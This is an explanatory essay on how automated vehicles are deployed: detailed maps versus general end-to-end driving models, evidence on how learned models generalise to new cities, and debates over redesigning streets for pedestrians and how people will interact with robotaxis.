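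Barrie Kirk, a Canadian consultant on automated vehicles, suggested a compromise to a parliamentary committee. In evidence published by openparliament.ca, he said that the first commandment was to have no special physical infrastructure, since no government could afford to upgrade everything before the cars arrived. Roads could be adapted once enough of the cars were in use, which is roughly how roads changed for ordinary cars.

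Jack Stilgoe, who studies the governance of new technology, rejects the idea that the cars manage on their own. In an interview with the Wilson Center, he said he didn't "buy" developers' claims that infrastructure needn't change, in the short term or the long term. Tennant and Stilgoe (2021), in *The attachments of 'autonomous' vehicles*, drew on 50 interviews with developers, researchers and others to examine what these cars depend on. He has a point, since a robotaxi needs a map, a mobile network and remote staff, and at Las Vegas airport it also has pick-up zones reserved for automated vehicles. But the company can extend its own maps and hire its own staff, so most of these needs don't raise Templeton's main concern, which was having to wait for a city to act.

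### Do operators still need maps and boundaries?

Waymo still maps every new area before its cars operate there, but it now describes the map's purpose differently. In 2020 it described a car that took the permanent features of a street from the map and used its sensors mainly for whatever moved. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) treats the map as a "prior", one more source of information beside the sensors, which helps most in poor visibility and on complicated roads and speeds up the checks before a launch. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) attributes the post to Srikanth Thirumalai, the company's head of onboard software. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the company's central AI model now produces detailed maps itself. That should make maps quicker to draw and correct,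 but Waymo's work in Munich still begins with mapping.

Waymo also prepares for each city separately. Its *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025) describes the same procedure for all of them: compare the car's driving with a proven baseline, look for local peculiarities, and refine the software where necessary. The company says it finds fewer peculiarities each time. In its August 2026 filing, it called the technology "highly transferable", but it still validates each new area before removing the driver.

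Waymo took about a year to prepare its service in San Diego. It was driving there by late 2025, according to The Robot Report. In July 2026, it announced in *From the road* (2026) that driverless rides would soon begin, for employees first, and it opened the service to the public in October. Waymo now prepares many cities at once. It counted "5+" major cities in July 2025 (Waymo, 2025), and by September 2026 it was in 14. In late October it announced nearly 250 square miles of new territory in five existing markets, to be added within a week. Extra money and staff may account for some of this growth, but it is what one would expect if less of the work were specific to each city.

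Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, rejects detailed maps. Miller's *Seeing Like a Sedan* recounts that he called them "a mistake" in 2019. Musk argued that a car that needs the map will fail when the street changes, and that the map is a waste of time if the car doesn't need it. This overlooks the way Waymo uses maps, which is similar to how a driver uses knowledge of a familiar road. The driver can manage without that knowledge on a strange road, but drives better with it.

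Tesla has nevertheless launched its robotaxis area by area. Tesla's *Get Started With Robotaxi* described the service as covering "limited areas of Austin, Texas". By June 2026 the cars were driving unsupervised across the whole Austin metropolitan area, according to CleanTechnica's *Tesla Expands Unsupervised Robotaxi Service To Whole Austin Metro Area* (2026). But in Houston, the company had started in April with two vehicles in a small zone. *Tesla confirms Cybercab rides are only launching in Austin, TX to start* (Alvarez, 2026) lists five cities with Tesla's Model Y taxis in September, while the purpose-built Cybercab was limited to parts of Austin.

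So Tesla still limits its service to set areas, even though it doesn't use detailed maps. Demand doesn't explain where it has drawn the boundaries. The Miami service area that Electrek described in July 2026 left out downtown, Miami Beach and the airport, where a taxi company would expect plenty of customers. Tesla probably left them out because its cars weren't ready for them or because it lacked permission.

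## The case for general self-driving

Tesla and several other developers expect limits on where their cars can drive to be temporary. They want general self-driving, a single system that can drive on any road without a survey or special equipment. Wayve, a British company that licenses driving software to carmakers, describes the goal as *Autonomy for any vehicle, anywhere*.

Engineers designed signs, lane lines and traffic signals for people, who drive using their eyes and brains, even in countries they have never visited. Cameras capture much the same view, so a computer that learns from enough examples of driving should be able to drive wherever people can. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, argues that experts were wrong to insist on lidar, radar and detailed maps. He says in Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* that Tesla has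 achieved "safe, comfortable and affordable autonomy with just cameras".

This is a good argument that roads supply enough visual information, but a weaker one that today's software can use it, because people also rely on a lifetime of knowledge from outside driving, such as why children run towards an ice cream van.

General self-driving systems can use other sensors besides cameras. Wayve's model can take in radar and lidar as well as seven or eight cameras, according to Ingenia's *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world*. Liu Xuan, a vice president of the Chinese developer DeepRoute.ai, told a conference in December 2026 that cameras would eventually be enough for driverless cars but lidar was still necessary for safety, as Ang (2026) reports in *Autonomous vehicles at scale will come within three years*.

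### How a learned driving model works

Traditional self-driving software has separate modules to detect objects, predict their movements and plan a path, and engineers design the format in which each module passes its results to the next. In an end-to-end system, they train the whole chain together, from sensor data to the car's path. Nvidia, the chip company, published a detailed account of one such system in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025). It works like this:

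1. Cameras around the car supply images from the last two seconds, together with a record of the car's own movement. The software converts all this into tokens, the small units of data that language models process.
2. A vision-language model, which Nvidia has already trained on questions about images and video, processes the tokens along with any navigation instruction.
3. The model generates a short explanation that links something in view to a decision, such as slowing down because the car ahead is braking.
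4. A smaller network uses the images and the explanation to produce a path of 64 points covering about six seconds. It plans in terms of acceleration and curvature, so that the car can physically follow the result.

The four steps take 99 milliseconds in total. Alpamayo-R1 consists of two networks that work as one system, and engineers can replace the vision-language model with a better one.

Training begins with imitation, in which the model learns from recordings to predict the path a human driver took. This works well for ordinary driving, because there are many recordings to learn from, but there are few of emergencies. *Alpamayo-R1* describes imitation-trained models as "brittle" in rare, dangerous situations.

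Nvidia added the explanations to deal with this. People and other AI models labelled recorded clips with the driver's decision and its cause. The labellers had to choose the cause from what happened in the two seconds before the decision. Otherwise they might have attributed a driver's braking to a pedestrian who appeared only afterwards, and the model would have learned a false connection.

The last stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Nvidia scored the quality of the explanation, whether the path matched it, and the path itself. The finished model planned up to 12% more accurately in difficult cases than a version that predicted only a path. In simulation, it left the road 35% less often and had 25% fewer close encounters. Those are large improvements, but the car may still leave the road far too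 often to drive alone.

Other researchers train models to predict what the cameras will see next, which gives them much more to learn from than a path alone. In *DriveVLA-W0* (2025), adding this task reduced one model's collision rate by 15.9% on the largest dataset. *DriveWAM* (2026) starts from a model built to generate video. Its average error over four seconds fell by 18%, from 1.01 to 0.83 metres, as the training set grew 25-fold, from 4,000 to 100,000 clips. The model was still improving, but at that rate, learning rare events from recordings alone would take a very large amount of data.

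A detailed map shows a car where the lanes go beyond the brow of a hill or behind a parked lorry. Without one, the car has to infer this from what it can see, but the company avoids the cost of surveying every street and keeping the survey up to date. Alex Kendall, Wayve's chief executive, told the Associated Press that his cars rely on neither detailed maps nor hand-written rules for every situation (Fortune, 2026). Waymo's technology has become more similar to Wayve's, since it also uses large learned models, but Waymo still maps each area first.

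### Does a learned model work in a new city?

Wayve has made the broadest attempt to test whether cars can learn to drive anywhere. Its *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025) describes taking one model to 90 cities across three continents in 90 days without retraining it. OTPP, a Canadian pension fund that has invested in Wayve, later put the total at more than 500 cities in Europe, North America and Japan.

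Only some of the 90 cities were driven "sight unseen." Wayve's own slides appear to show that 14% of them, or about 13 cities, were entirely absent from its training data, while another 47% were represented by limited data from partners. Driving in 13 new cities would still be a serious test, but a person was supervising, and the number of cities doesn't measure how often that person had to take over.

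Wayve's move from Britain to the United States in late 2024 is more informative because the company measured the change. The model did poorly at first. It performed five times better after 100 hours of American driving data and 40 times better after another 400, according to EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI*. UKTN (2025) reported that by then it was doing about as well as in Britain. When Wayve went on to Germany, the model, without any German training, did three times better than it had on arrival in America.

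Supporters can fairly point out that 500 hours of local data is very little, and that ten cars could collect it in a few weeks. But if that data made the model 40 times better, then without it the model was far from fit to carry passengers on its own. The evidence favours a little local preparation over none.

Variety in training data seems to matter more than quantity. Autonomous Vehicle International reported that, in every region, Wayve's models trained on data from several countries beat models trained only on local data. *Geographic Diversity Beats Data Volume for Cross-Domain Generalization* (2026) found that a model for identifying complex traffic situations did better on an unfamiliar dataset when trained on 63,000 scenarios from varied places than when trained on 200,000 from one place. A company that sells cars in many countries can gather varied data more easily than a taxi company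 with a few service areas.

In academic tests, researchers can control what a model has seen. *Don't Test Where You Trained* (Poh, Rösch and Stiller, 2026) examined NAVSIM, a standard set of recorded drives for scoring end-to-end models, and found that 89.6% of its test scenes lay within four metres of a training scene. A model could therefore score well by remembering the street. The researchers divided the recordings again so that the training and test areas did not overlap. They then trained each model once on the original split and once on the new one, and compared the results on the same 7,941 scenes, which were in neither training set.

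| Model | Score with the original training set | Score with separate training areas | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrivoR (cameras) | 93.2 | 89.7 | 3.4 |
| DiffusionDrive (cameras and lidar) | 87.5 | 81.4 | 6.1 |
| Latent TransFuser (cameras) | 81.0 | 77.2 | 3.8 |
| Ego-MLP (no view of the road) | 64.3 | 62.8 | 1.5 |

Most of the skill carried over, but serious failures became more common. DiffusionDrive scored zero in 10.6% of scenes, up from 5.4%. Nearly all of its drop in performance came at places that the original training drives had passed. Elsewhere, the two versions did about equally well, so the original training set had taught DiffusionDrive particular streets but hardly any extra driving skill. DrivoR, which has no map component, also benefited from having trained on the same places, so a network can depend on local knowledge even without using a map.

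Researchers disagree about how much it matters if a city is missing from the training data. Löwens and colleagues removed Pittsburgh and found no loss for DrivoR, in a test that included partly computer-generated scenes. When Poh and colleagues did the same with the other two camera-based models, using real recordings, both lost about 11 points in Pittsburgh and less than one point in the other cities. All these models learned from roughly 85,000 scenes, a tiny fraction of what a carmaker collects, so the size of the drop is little guide to how Tesla's or Wayve's systems would perform. But the drop does mean that good results in familiar cities are poor evidence of general ability.

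Moving between countries can be harder. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) took a model trained only in Boston and tested it in three parts of Singapore, where traffic keeps to the left. Its average path error rose from 0.61 metres to between 1.06 and 1.32 metres, and its collision rate from 0.01% to between 0.10% and 0.51%. Letting the model adapt as it drove recovered between a tenth and a third of the lost path accuracy. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) adapted a Singapore model to Boston and Pittsburgh using a reward function, without recordings of local drivers. The adapted model did much better than the original. If that method works at full scale, a company could prepare for a new city without sending out a fleet to collect examples.

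### One system, many cars

The commercial case depends on spreading development costs over many cars. A robotaxi company that maps and checks each city has to repeat that work wherever it expands. A general system is expensive to develop, but its developer can then send it to another million cars as a software update.

Wayve licenses its software to manufacturers and doesn't plan to own the cars. OTPP argues that this needs less capital than building a fleet and engineering each location separately. Kendall told UKTN that carmakers want to offer automated driving in different markets and models "without costly, time-intensive re-engineering". DeepRoute.ai also sells to carmakers, and says more than 600,000 cars had its driver-assistance system in December 2026, twice as many as in April.

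Private buyers also strengthen the case for general self-driving, because they want one car for all their trips. Many will pay for a system that they still have to supervise. Tesla had 1.74 million active subscriptions to its supervised system in the third quarter of 2026, up 67% in a year, according to *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”* (苏, 2026), a Tencent report on the company's results. More than three-quarters of its new cars in North America came with a subscription. These customers help pay for development years before the cars can drive themselves, and some of their driving can become training data.

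A software update isn't always enough, though. *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla did not answer a question about upgrading the computers in its older cars. If the finished model needs a newer computer, owners of those cars will need new hardware. Countries also have their own rules, and even a simple software change can need a regulator's permission. In Europe, Tesla is reducing the margin by which its system may exceed the speed limit from 50% to 10%, a change that the Dutch vehicle authority approved in November, according to *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026).

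### What Tesla has deployed

Tesla sells Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which is only a Level 2 system despite its name. Owners can use it across most of the North American road network without waiting for Tesla to prepare each city. *Tesla FSD Now Permitted in 11 European Countries* (Herger, 2026) lists the countries that had allowed it by mid-November. Italy followed a week later (Chen, 2026, *Tesla’s assisted driving system gets the green light for rollout in Italy*). According to *Musk Expects Tesla FSD Approvals in the EU and China in December* (EconoTimes, 2026), an EU committee was due to vote on wider approval on 15 December, and FSD had only limited availability in China.

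Tesla's driverless service is far smaller. It began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025 with ten to twelve cars, each with an employee on board to monitor the driving. Rides without a monitor began in January 2026, according to EVXL's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Crash Every 57,000 Miles* (2026). By July, Tesla was reporting unsupervised driving in six cities in two states.

By early December Tesla's robotaxi fleet had more than 1,300 vehicles, most of them in Texas and Florida, according to a crowd-sourced count cited in Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*. The Austin service area was expanding to the northern suburbs of Round Rock and Cedar Park. The Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals, was operating in Austin and Dallas and was due to start in Miami on 10 December.

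The number of cars carrying passengers may be lower. Tesla had registered 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas by late November, but riders had logged only 518 of them (Hale, 2026, *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas*). In Houston, Tesla had 34 cars to cover its newly enlarged area in October (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla makes another joke of its Robotaxi geofence expansion*).

Mileage gives a better idea of scale. In the week ending 18 October, Tesla's cars drove 438,000 miles in Austin without a monitor. According to *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026), Tesla's best week to that point totalled 558,000 miles across all its markets, while Waymo averaged 3.9 million miles a week in the spring.

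On 2 December, Tesla announced that its robotaxis had passed 10 million autonomous miles, but did not make clear whether that included supervised miles. Tencent's report put the driverless total at nearly 3.2 million km, or about 2 million miles, at the end of September. If all 10 million miles were driverless, Tesla's cars must have averaged nearly 900,000 miles a week over the next nine weeks. That is possible, since Tesla had been reporting double-digit weekly increases, but the 10 million may well include miles with someone in the driver's seat.

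### Why a general system started inside a geofence

A supervised system can be very useful while still making mistakes, because the driver corrects them. Fortune (2025) reported that, in July 2025, volunteers' records for a since-replaced version of Tesla's system showed one critical disengagement, where the driver had to intervene, about every 340 miles. A busy taxi can cover that distance in a few days, so a driverless fleet with that record would have needed frequent rescues.

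Limiting driverless cars to a set area makes the problem smaller. Tesla can test the streets in that area thoroughly, exclude the ones that cause trouble, and keep staff nearby to collect stranded cars. It can also begin in states with few restrictions on driverless cars. Demonstrating safety takes an enormous number of miles, so a company has good reason to start with a limited set of streets.

Supporters regard the boundary as temporary. In *Cybercab Scale-up*, Paxton (2026) interprets Tesla's strategy as a bet that end-to-end learning will let it expand faster and to more cities than Waymo. He sees some support in Wayve's 90-city tour and in the number of countries where Tesla's driver assistance already works. Tesla's rapid growth in 2026 is consistent with his view. The company now promises unsupervised driving in customers' own cars in 2027, although Elon Musk's earlier such forecasts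 have been wrong.

Critics see a concession in Tesla's adoption of much of the slow, area-by-area method it spent years criticising. Its supervised cars already drive all over Houston, yet only a few dozen of its taxis could work there without a driver. Some critics doubt that the taxis have reached Level 4. Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, cites five interventions by remote operators recorded in American crash reports. Whether these rule out Level 4 depends on whether the operators advised the cars or took over the driving.

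Both sides have a point because they are talking about different abilities. Tesla has shown that one system can drive in thousands of places with a person ready to correct it, but not that the system can drive without that person in a place Tesla hasn't checked. Tesla would provide much better evidence by removing the supervision requirement across a whole state at once, including towns where it has never run a taxi. Opening new cities faster wouldn't settle the matter, since Waymo is doing that too, with maps.

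### Does general self-driving have to mean Level 5?

Many developers who want a general system don't promise Level 5. Nvidia presents Alpamayo-R1 as a path to Level 4, and Wayve's slides describe a product that "scales from L2+ to L4", although its website also mentions "all levels of driving automation". These developers want one system to learn to drive in many places, but it could still be designed not to operate in thick snow or on roads that its manufacturer hasn't approved.

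For most buyers, a very wide Level 4 would be nearly as good as Level 5, provided the car kept its steering wheel. The owner could sleep on the motorway and drive the last few miles up a snowy track. Without a wheel, the owner can't take the car anywhere the system can't drive, and an owner who lives outside the geofence couldn't even leave home in it. This could soon become a practical problem, because Tesla has suggested that private customers may receive Cybercabs by the end of 2026. Dow (2026) objects in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel* that those customers wouldn't be able to use them at all.

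## The case for designing city streets around people

Waymo and Tesla disagree about maps, but both build cars for streets as they are today. Many city planners want to rebuild streets for people who walk, cycle or take the bus, and have automated cars adapt to the new design.

The fullest statement of this view is *Blueprint for Autonomous Urbanism* (second edition, 2019), published by the National Association of City Transportation Officials (NACTO), a coalition of big-city transport departments in North America. NACTO advises cities to reject demands for infrastructure that serves only automated vehicles, such as reserved lanes or beacons that help the vehicles detect pedestrians. It wants people on foot to be "detected, not connected", so that nobody has to carry a transmitter to be safe. Templeton also objects to cars that need special roads, but he objects because carmakers would have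 to wait for cities, while NACTO is worried about the space and money that cities would give up.

### What NACTO would build

On most of NACTO's streets, traffic lanes are no wider than 10 feet (3 metres), because people drive more slowly in narrow lanes. The citywide speed limit is 25 mph, but the limit in the centre and near schools is usually 15 to 20 mph. Some residential streets are open only to local traffic and deliveries, at 10 mph. Wherever people have to cross three or more lanes, there is an island to wait on.

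People could also cross in the middle of a block, at marked points every 50 to 100 feet. In NACTO's example, reaching a building across the street today means walking 260 feet via the junction, which takes 100 seconds. On the new street, the walk is 80 feet and takes 23 seconds. That is about 3.5 feet a second, an ordinary walking pace, so the example allows no time for waiting at the kerb and works only if cars leave gaps or give way. NACTO expects automated cars to do so. It imagines a man whose wheelchair hits a piece of litter halfway across, and the approaching car slows from 15 to 10 mph to give him more room.

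Much of the kerb that now holds parked cars would become a "flex zone", whose use changes during the day. Lorries would unload there before the morning rush, commuters would get out there from about 7:30, and street vendors would serve lunch. Buses and bicycles would get priority, followed by deliveries and then cars carrying individual passengers, with or without drivers. Taxis on a main street would normally turn into a side street to drop off passengers. Robotaxi customers may not like this. Riders quoted in *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) already complain of "invisible bus stops", and one had to walk along the road beside moving traffic because the car had stopped about 50 metres past the pick-up point.

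The case for buses rests on how many people each lane can carry. NACTO estimates that a lane of private cars carries at most 1,600 people an hour, a bus lane 8,000, and a busway or tramway in the street 25,000. It also says that moving 10,000 people an hour takes either two bus lanes or 13 lanes of ordinary road. The 13-lane figure understates what cars can carry, since it assumes about one person in each. At 1,600 people per lane, seven lanes would be enough, but buses would still need less than a third as many.

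None of these changes depends on automation, as NACTO acknowledges, so a city can start now without guessing when automated cars will arrive. Toronto redesigned King Street to favour public transport, and ridership rose by 17% in a year. Automated cars would mainly help to enforce the speed limit, because a car that keeps to 25 mph also slows the drivers behind it.

### How pedestrians lost the street

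NACTO's chair, Janette Sadik-Khan, writes in the *Blueprint* that cities responded to the first cars by clearing obstacles from kerb to kerb, including pedestrians. *We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars*, Jack Stilgoe's article in Issues in Science and Technology, summarises the historian Peter Norton's account of how this happened. In the 1920s the American motor industry argued that the benefits of cars justified modernising whole cities. Cities reorganised their streets for cars in the name of efficiency and safety, and the American Automobile Association led a campaign to teach schoolchildren the new rules. People who had been using the street became "pedestrians", or "jaywalkers" if they broke the rules. A "jay" was a country bumpkin, so the word shamed people for crossing where they liked. By the 1930s most people accepted that cars had priority.

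The outcome could have been different. In 1923, Cincinnati residents petitioned for a law requiring every car to have a device that limited its speed to 25 mph. Motoring interests campaigned against it, and voters rejected it. NACTO now proposes using software to set the same limit.

Norton's history is good evidence that priority on a street is a political choice, but it is a weaker guide to what automated cars will bring. Drivers in the 1920s wanted people out of the way partly because drivers could not be relied on to stop, and automated cars should be better at that. Stilgoe still sees signs of the old habit of expecting streets to adapt to cars. In 2015 a Volvo executive was showing a prototype to the mayor of Los Angeles when it lost track of the lane markings, and he told the mayor, "You need to paint the bloody roads here!" The executive was joking, and repainting lane markings does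 not harm pedestrians, but Stilgoe's serious worry is that companies will be tempted to simplify the car's task by forcing pedestrians off the roads.

### Andrew Ng and the pogo stick

In 2018 Andrew Ng seemed to confirm that worry. He chaired Drive.ai, a start-up then preparing to run automated vans in Frisco, Texas. A reporter from *The Verge* asked him whether a car could cope with a pedestrian on a pogo stick if it had never encountered one. Ng thought many teams' cars could do so at a crossing, but said that bouncing down the middle of a highway would be really dangerous. He said companies should work with the government to "ask people to be lawful and considerate" rather than build AI to solve the pogo-stick problem, and that safety depended on more than the quality of the AI.

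Brooks quoted the passage in *Bothersome Bystanders and Self Driving Cars*, but said he really hoped Ng hadn't said it and addressed his reply to an imaginary "Professor Confused". Developers had promised cars that would fit into existing streets and end road deaths. If the cars could do this only once everybody had learned to behave differently, Brooks replied sarcastically, the government could ask people to behave today and save 35,000 American lives a year without waiting for the cars. His example was drunk driving, which people still do although it is illegal. He added that a company can't count on changing the behaviour of people who aren't its customers, and pedestrians would take on risk from cars they weren't riding in.

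Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, told Bloomberg that Ng was "just redefining the goalposts to make the job easier". He said that if self-driving cars were safe only when completely segregated from pedestrians and human drivers, we already had that technology in trains. According to D Magazine, the vans Ng planned for Frisco would be bright orange, with panels to display messages and a backup driver up front. Ng expected people to treat them like ambulances or school buses, which people already walk and drive around differently.

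So Ng was asking people to change their behaviour, whereas in 2016 he and Lin had proposed changing the roads. He wasn't asking for segregation either, so Marcus, in his remark about trains, was criticising a plan Ng hadn't proposed. The phrase about "training bystanders", which drew much of the criticism, was the reporter's paraphrase.

Ng was also right about the highway. Even if its computer reacts instantly, a car braking hard (at 7 metres per second squared) needs about 17 metres to stop from 35 mph, 9 metres from 25 mph and 3 metres from 15 mph. No software can save somebody who jumps out within the car's stopping distance, as one of Brooks's readers pointed out. Every traffic system relies on people rarely doing this.

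Brooks's comparisons support his case less well. People make way for an ambulance because somebody may be dying, and that reason doesn't apply to a taxi. American law protects children near a school bus by making drivers stop. NACTO asks cities to design for a small child, who can't be relied on to be lawful or considerate. Brooks is also right, in his joke about drunk driving, that requests alone don't change behaviour much. A city that cuts the limit from 35 to 25 mph halves the braking distance for everybody, including people who never heard the request.

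Brooks and Ng disagreed less than the insults suggest. In the comments under his post, Brooks wrote that cities would have to change and people would have to adapt, over decades. He was annoyed that Ng, who had announced that self-driving cars were already here, was now asking for help. That was a fair complaint about hype. But Ng's position was stronger than his critics allowed, if he meant that people should take ordinary care near traffic and wasn't excusing cars that couldn't deal with ordinary people.

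### A game of chicken at the kerb

Adam Millard-Ball, a planning researcher then at the University of California, Santa Cruz, saw the opposite danger, that pedestrians would take advantage of the cars. His *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) compares a street crossing to the game in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses.

The table below gives invented payoffs in seconds, with the pedestrian's first and the car passenger's second. Whoever gives way loses 10 seconds. A collision is as bad as losing a million seconds.

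| | Car drives on | Car gives way |
|---|---|---|
| **Pedestrian crosses** | −1,000,000, −1,000,000 | 0, −10 |
| **Pedestrian waits** | −10, 0 | −10, −10 |

When a pedestrian wants to cross in front of a car, there are two stable outcomes: the pedestrian crosses and the car gives way, or the pedestrian waits and the car drives on. In each, neither side could do better by changing its choice alone. Local custom helps decide which outcome people expect, as Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* explains.

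A human driver might be drunk or looking at a phone, so there is some chance, *p*, that the car won't stop. A pedestrian who crosses then loses *p* × 1,000,000 seconds on average, while one who waits loses 10, so crossing is worthwhile only if *p* is below 1 in 100,000. Millard-Ball says this is why people on most streets wait even when they have the right of way.

If a car always gives way when it has room to stop, *p* is close to zero, and the pedestrian's best choice is always to cross. Suppose a car takes 9 seconds to travel a 100-metre block at 25 mph, and each person who steps out delays it by 10 seconds. With one person per block, its average speed falls to about 12 mph. With three, it falls below 6 mph. On a busy shopping street, people might never stop crossing. Brooks similarly expected driverless cars to be stuck for hours in Central Square in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Drivers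 get through there because pedestrians take pity on them and wave them on, and he thought driverless cars could neither read the gesture nor return it.

Millard-Ball would be content with slow cars. People might walk or cycle instead, and planners could move drop-off points to the edge of the shopping district. Passengers and taxi companies would be less content, and they could ask the city to put up fences to stop people crossing, or to fine those who do. In this model, the fine needn't be large. If police catch one offender in 100, a fine that feels worse than losing 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, is enough to make people wait. Cities could also hold pedestrians liable for collisions, which would repeat the 1920s restrictions on pedestrians, this time because automated cars stop too readily. Alternatively, people might keep driving themselves rather than switch to automated cars, because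 a human driver can still frighten pedestrians into waiting.

### Do people take advantage of robotaxis?

Millard-Ball had not stepped in front of an automated car when he published his prediction. He told UC Santa Cruz's *Driving Change* that he wanted to try it but always noticed the cars a bit too late. Others have since tested parts of the prediction.

Hulse (2022), in *Pedestrians' perceived vulnerability and observed behaviours relating to crossing and passing interactions*, watched 330 pedestrians, joggers and cyclists meet automated shuttle pods in a shared space in London. They took no undue risks, and people who were bold at first became less so. *Wait or cross?* (2026) reviews earlier studies and finds that they conflict. In an Australian survey, 493 people said they were more willing to cross in front of automated vehicles than human-driven ones, but 60 people in a French virtual-reality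 experiment hesitated and started crossing later. Questionnaire answers are probably weaker evidence than observed behaviour.

Experience may make people bolder. In *The Formation of Trust in Autonomous Vehicles after Interacting with Robotaxis*, Chang, Yi and colleagues (2025) had 33 people repeatedly cross a road in a Chinese robotaxi zone for 20 minutes. Afterwards they trusted the cars more. Trust was highest among people who admitted to careless crossing or who seldom gave way to vehicles, perhaps because the cars had always stopped for them. Millard-Ball described this process. But the researchers had told participants to cross as often as possible, and the published results cover trust, not whether anyone took more risks.

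The closest thing to a direct test is *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, by Soni and Fox (2026). They programmed a small automated vehicle to give way only some of the time, with a greater chance of yielding as it got closer. Twenty-seven volunteers each crossed its path 20 times, and pedestrians won 57% of the contested crossings. Their behaviour was consistent with treating a collision as no worse than a three-second delay. This was less reckless than it sounds, because the vehicle moved at 0.2 metres a second and carried an operator who could cut the power. The operator made three emergency stops, and the volunteers involved said they had been testing the operator on purpose and wouldn't have been so aggressive without that safeguard. The sample is small, but these volunteers did what the game predicts once they knew that the vehicle would stop.

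Drivers exploit cautious cars too. A rider quoted in *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* said the robotaxi "doesn't dare to compete for lanes", so other cars cut in front of it.

Waymo has responded by making its cars less timid. In *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, Bindley (2025) quotes a product director, Chris Ludwick, who says the company has been trying to make them "confidently assertive" because cars that are too passive disrupt traffic. One San Francisco pedestrian was startled when a Waymo began accelerating as soon as he had passed the front of it. A year earlier, Geoffrey Fowler, a *Washington Post* journalist, filmed more than a dozen Waymo cars failing to yield to him at a marked crossing within a week. The road had a 35 mph limit, according to Pixel Envy's *Waymo Cars Usually Fail to Yield to Pedestrians at a Crosswalk*. Fowler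 wrote that he could make a car stop by darting into the road, but that he hadn't been taught to cross that way (quoted in Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop for Pedestrians in Crosswalks?*). Waymo didn't admit breaking any law, but acknowledged that its cars could improve.

Millard-Ball's assumption that the cars always give way is therefore wrong for Waymo, at least at some crossings. The cars haven't frozen and San Francisco hasn't needed fences, but the company has in effect decided how long people wait at the kerb. If Fowler is right that the cars would have stopped if he had darted out, they also reward the wrong behaviour, since they often drove past when he stepped out and waited. NACTO wants cities to require the cars to yield in all conditions. That would bring back the delays, though lower speeds would reduce them. Slowing gently to a halt and speeding up again adds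 about 5.6 seconds to a car's journey at 25 mph and 3.4 seconds at 15 mph, not counting the time it is stopped.

### Driverless buses and driverless taxis

Jarrett Walker, a public transport consultant, argued in Human Transit's *Are Fully Driverless Vehicles Coming Soon?* (2016) that buses and trains on fixed routes had the most to gain from Level 4. A bus route is a very small operating domain, and nobody expects the bus to leave it. The operator can make the driving easier with dedicated lanes and automated stopping, which are worth more investment on busier routes. Drivers' pay is the main limit on how much service an agency can run, so driverless buses could come far more often. Vancouver's SkyTrain, which has no drivers and runs on its own track, comes every two to three minutes at peak times.

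Walker thought driverless taxis would have to wait for Level 5. A reader, R. A. Fontes, replied that covering one city such as San Francisco wasn't much harder than covering its bus routes and was "mostly just additional grunt work". Fontes was right about San Francisco, where Level 4 robotaxis opened to the public.

Automation also cuts the cost per ride more for taxis than for buses. If a driver costs $30 an hour, removing the driver saves $15 a ride in a taxi that makes two trips an hour, but only $1 a ride on a bus that 30 people board each hour. Cheap robotaxis could therefore take passengers from buses even though buses are easier to automate. Walker's other argument still holds. A dense city doesn't have enough road for everybody to move from large vehicles into small ones, even if the small ones drive themselves.

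Robotaxis can still coexist with the streets NACTO wants. A car that can stop in 3 metres can use narrow, slow streets, and a company can program its whole fleet to obey a new speed limit. Robotaxis don't need parking spaces in the centre. They can also serve late-night trips and thinly populated suburbs, where buses run nearly empty, and NACTO's vision includes limited ride-hailing for such places. The conflict is over the amount of traffic. NACTO cites an estimate that ride-hailing adds 2.2 miles of driving for each mile of private driving it replaces, even if passengers share half of the trips. It proposes charging for road use and giving buses their own lanes, which would work equally well for taxis with drivers.

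### Should cities close districts to human drivers?

The crossing game provides the best argument for closing a district to human drivers, which Brooks had predicted a major city would do. On a mixed street, a pedestrian can't assume that the next car will stop. Suppose only one car in ten has a human driver, and that driver fails to give way one time in 1,000. For a pedestrian who can't tell the cars apart, the chance that the next car won't stop is 1 in 10,000, which is still ten times too high to make crossing worthwhile at the payoffs in the table. A ban on human drivers would remove that risk, but a light that identifies automated cars, like the roof lights on the robotaxis in Chang and colleagues' experiment, would remove much of it without a ban.

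The ban would also exclude residents with ordinary cars and plumbers with ordinary vans. NACTO estimates that even if every new vehicle were fully automated, such vehicles would take at least two decades to make up 90% of those on the road. Meanwhile, robotaxis could fill the space left by other cars, so the streets might be safer but just as crowded. If a city wants a quieter centre, it makes more sense to restrict private cars and taxis of every kind, and to admit buses, deliveries and vehicles carrying people who can't walk far, with a speed limit of 10 mph. Cities can do this with existing vehicles. A ban on human drivers would be easier to justify once most vehicles entering the district drove themselves.

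## Is Level 5 a realistic near-term target?

A city may wait a long time for most vehicles to drive themselves, because many people will keep an ordinary car until an automated one can take them everywhere. Arguments about when such cars will arrive often fail to separate the claims that Level 5 is possible, that it is near, and that it would be worth the extra work once Level 4 cars can drive on most roads in most weather.

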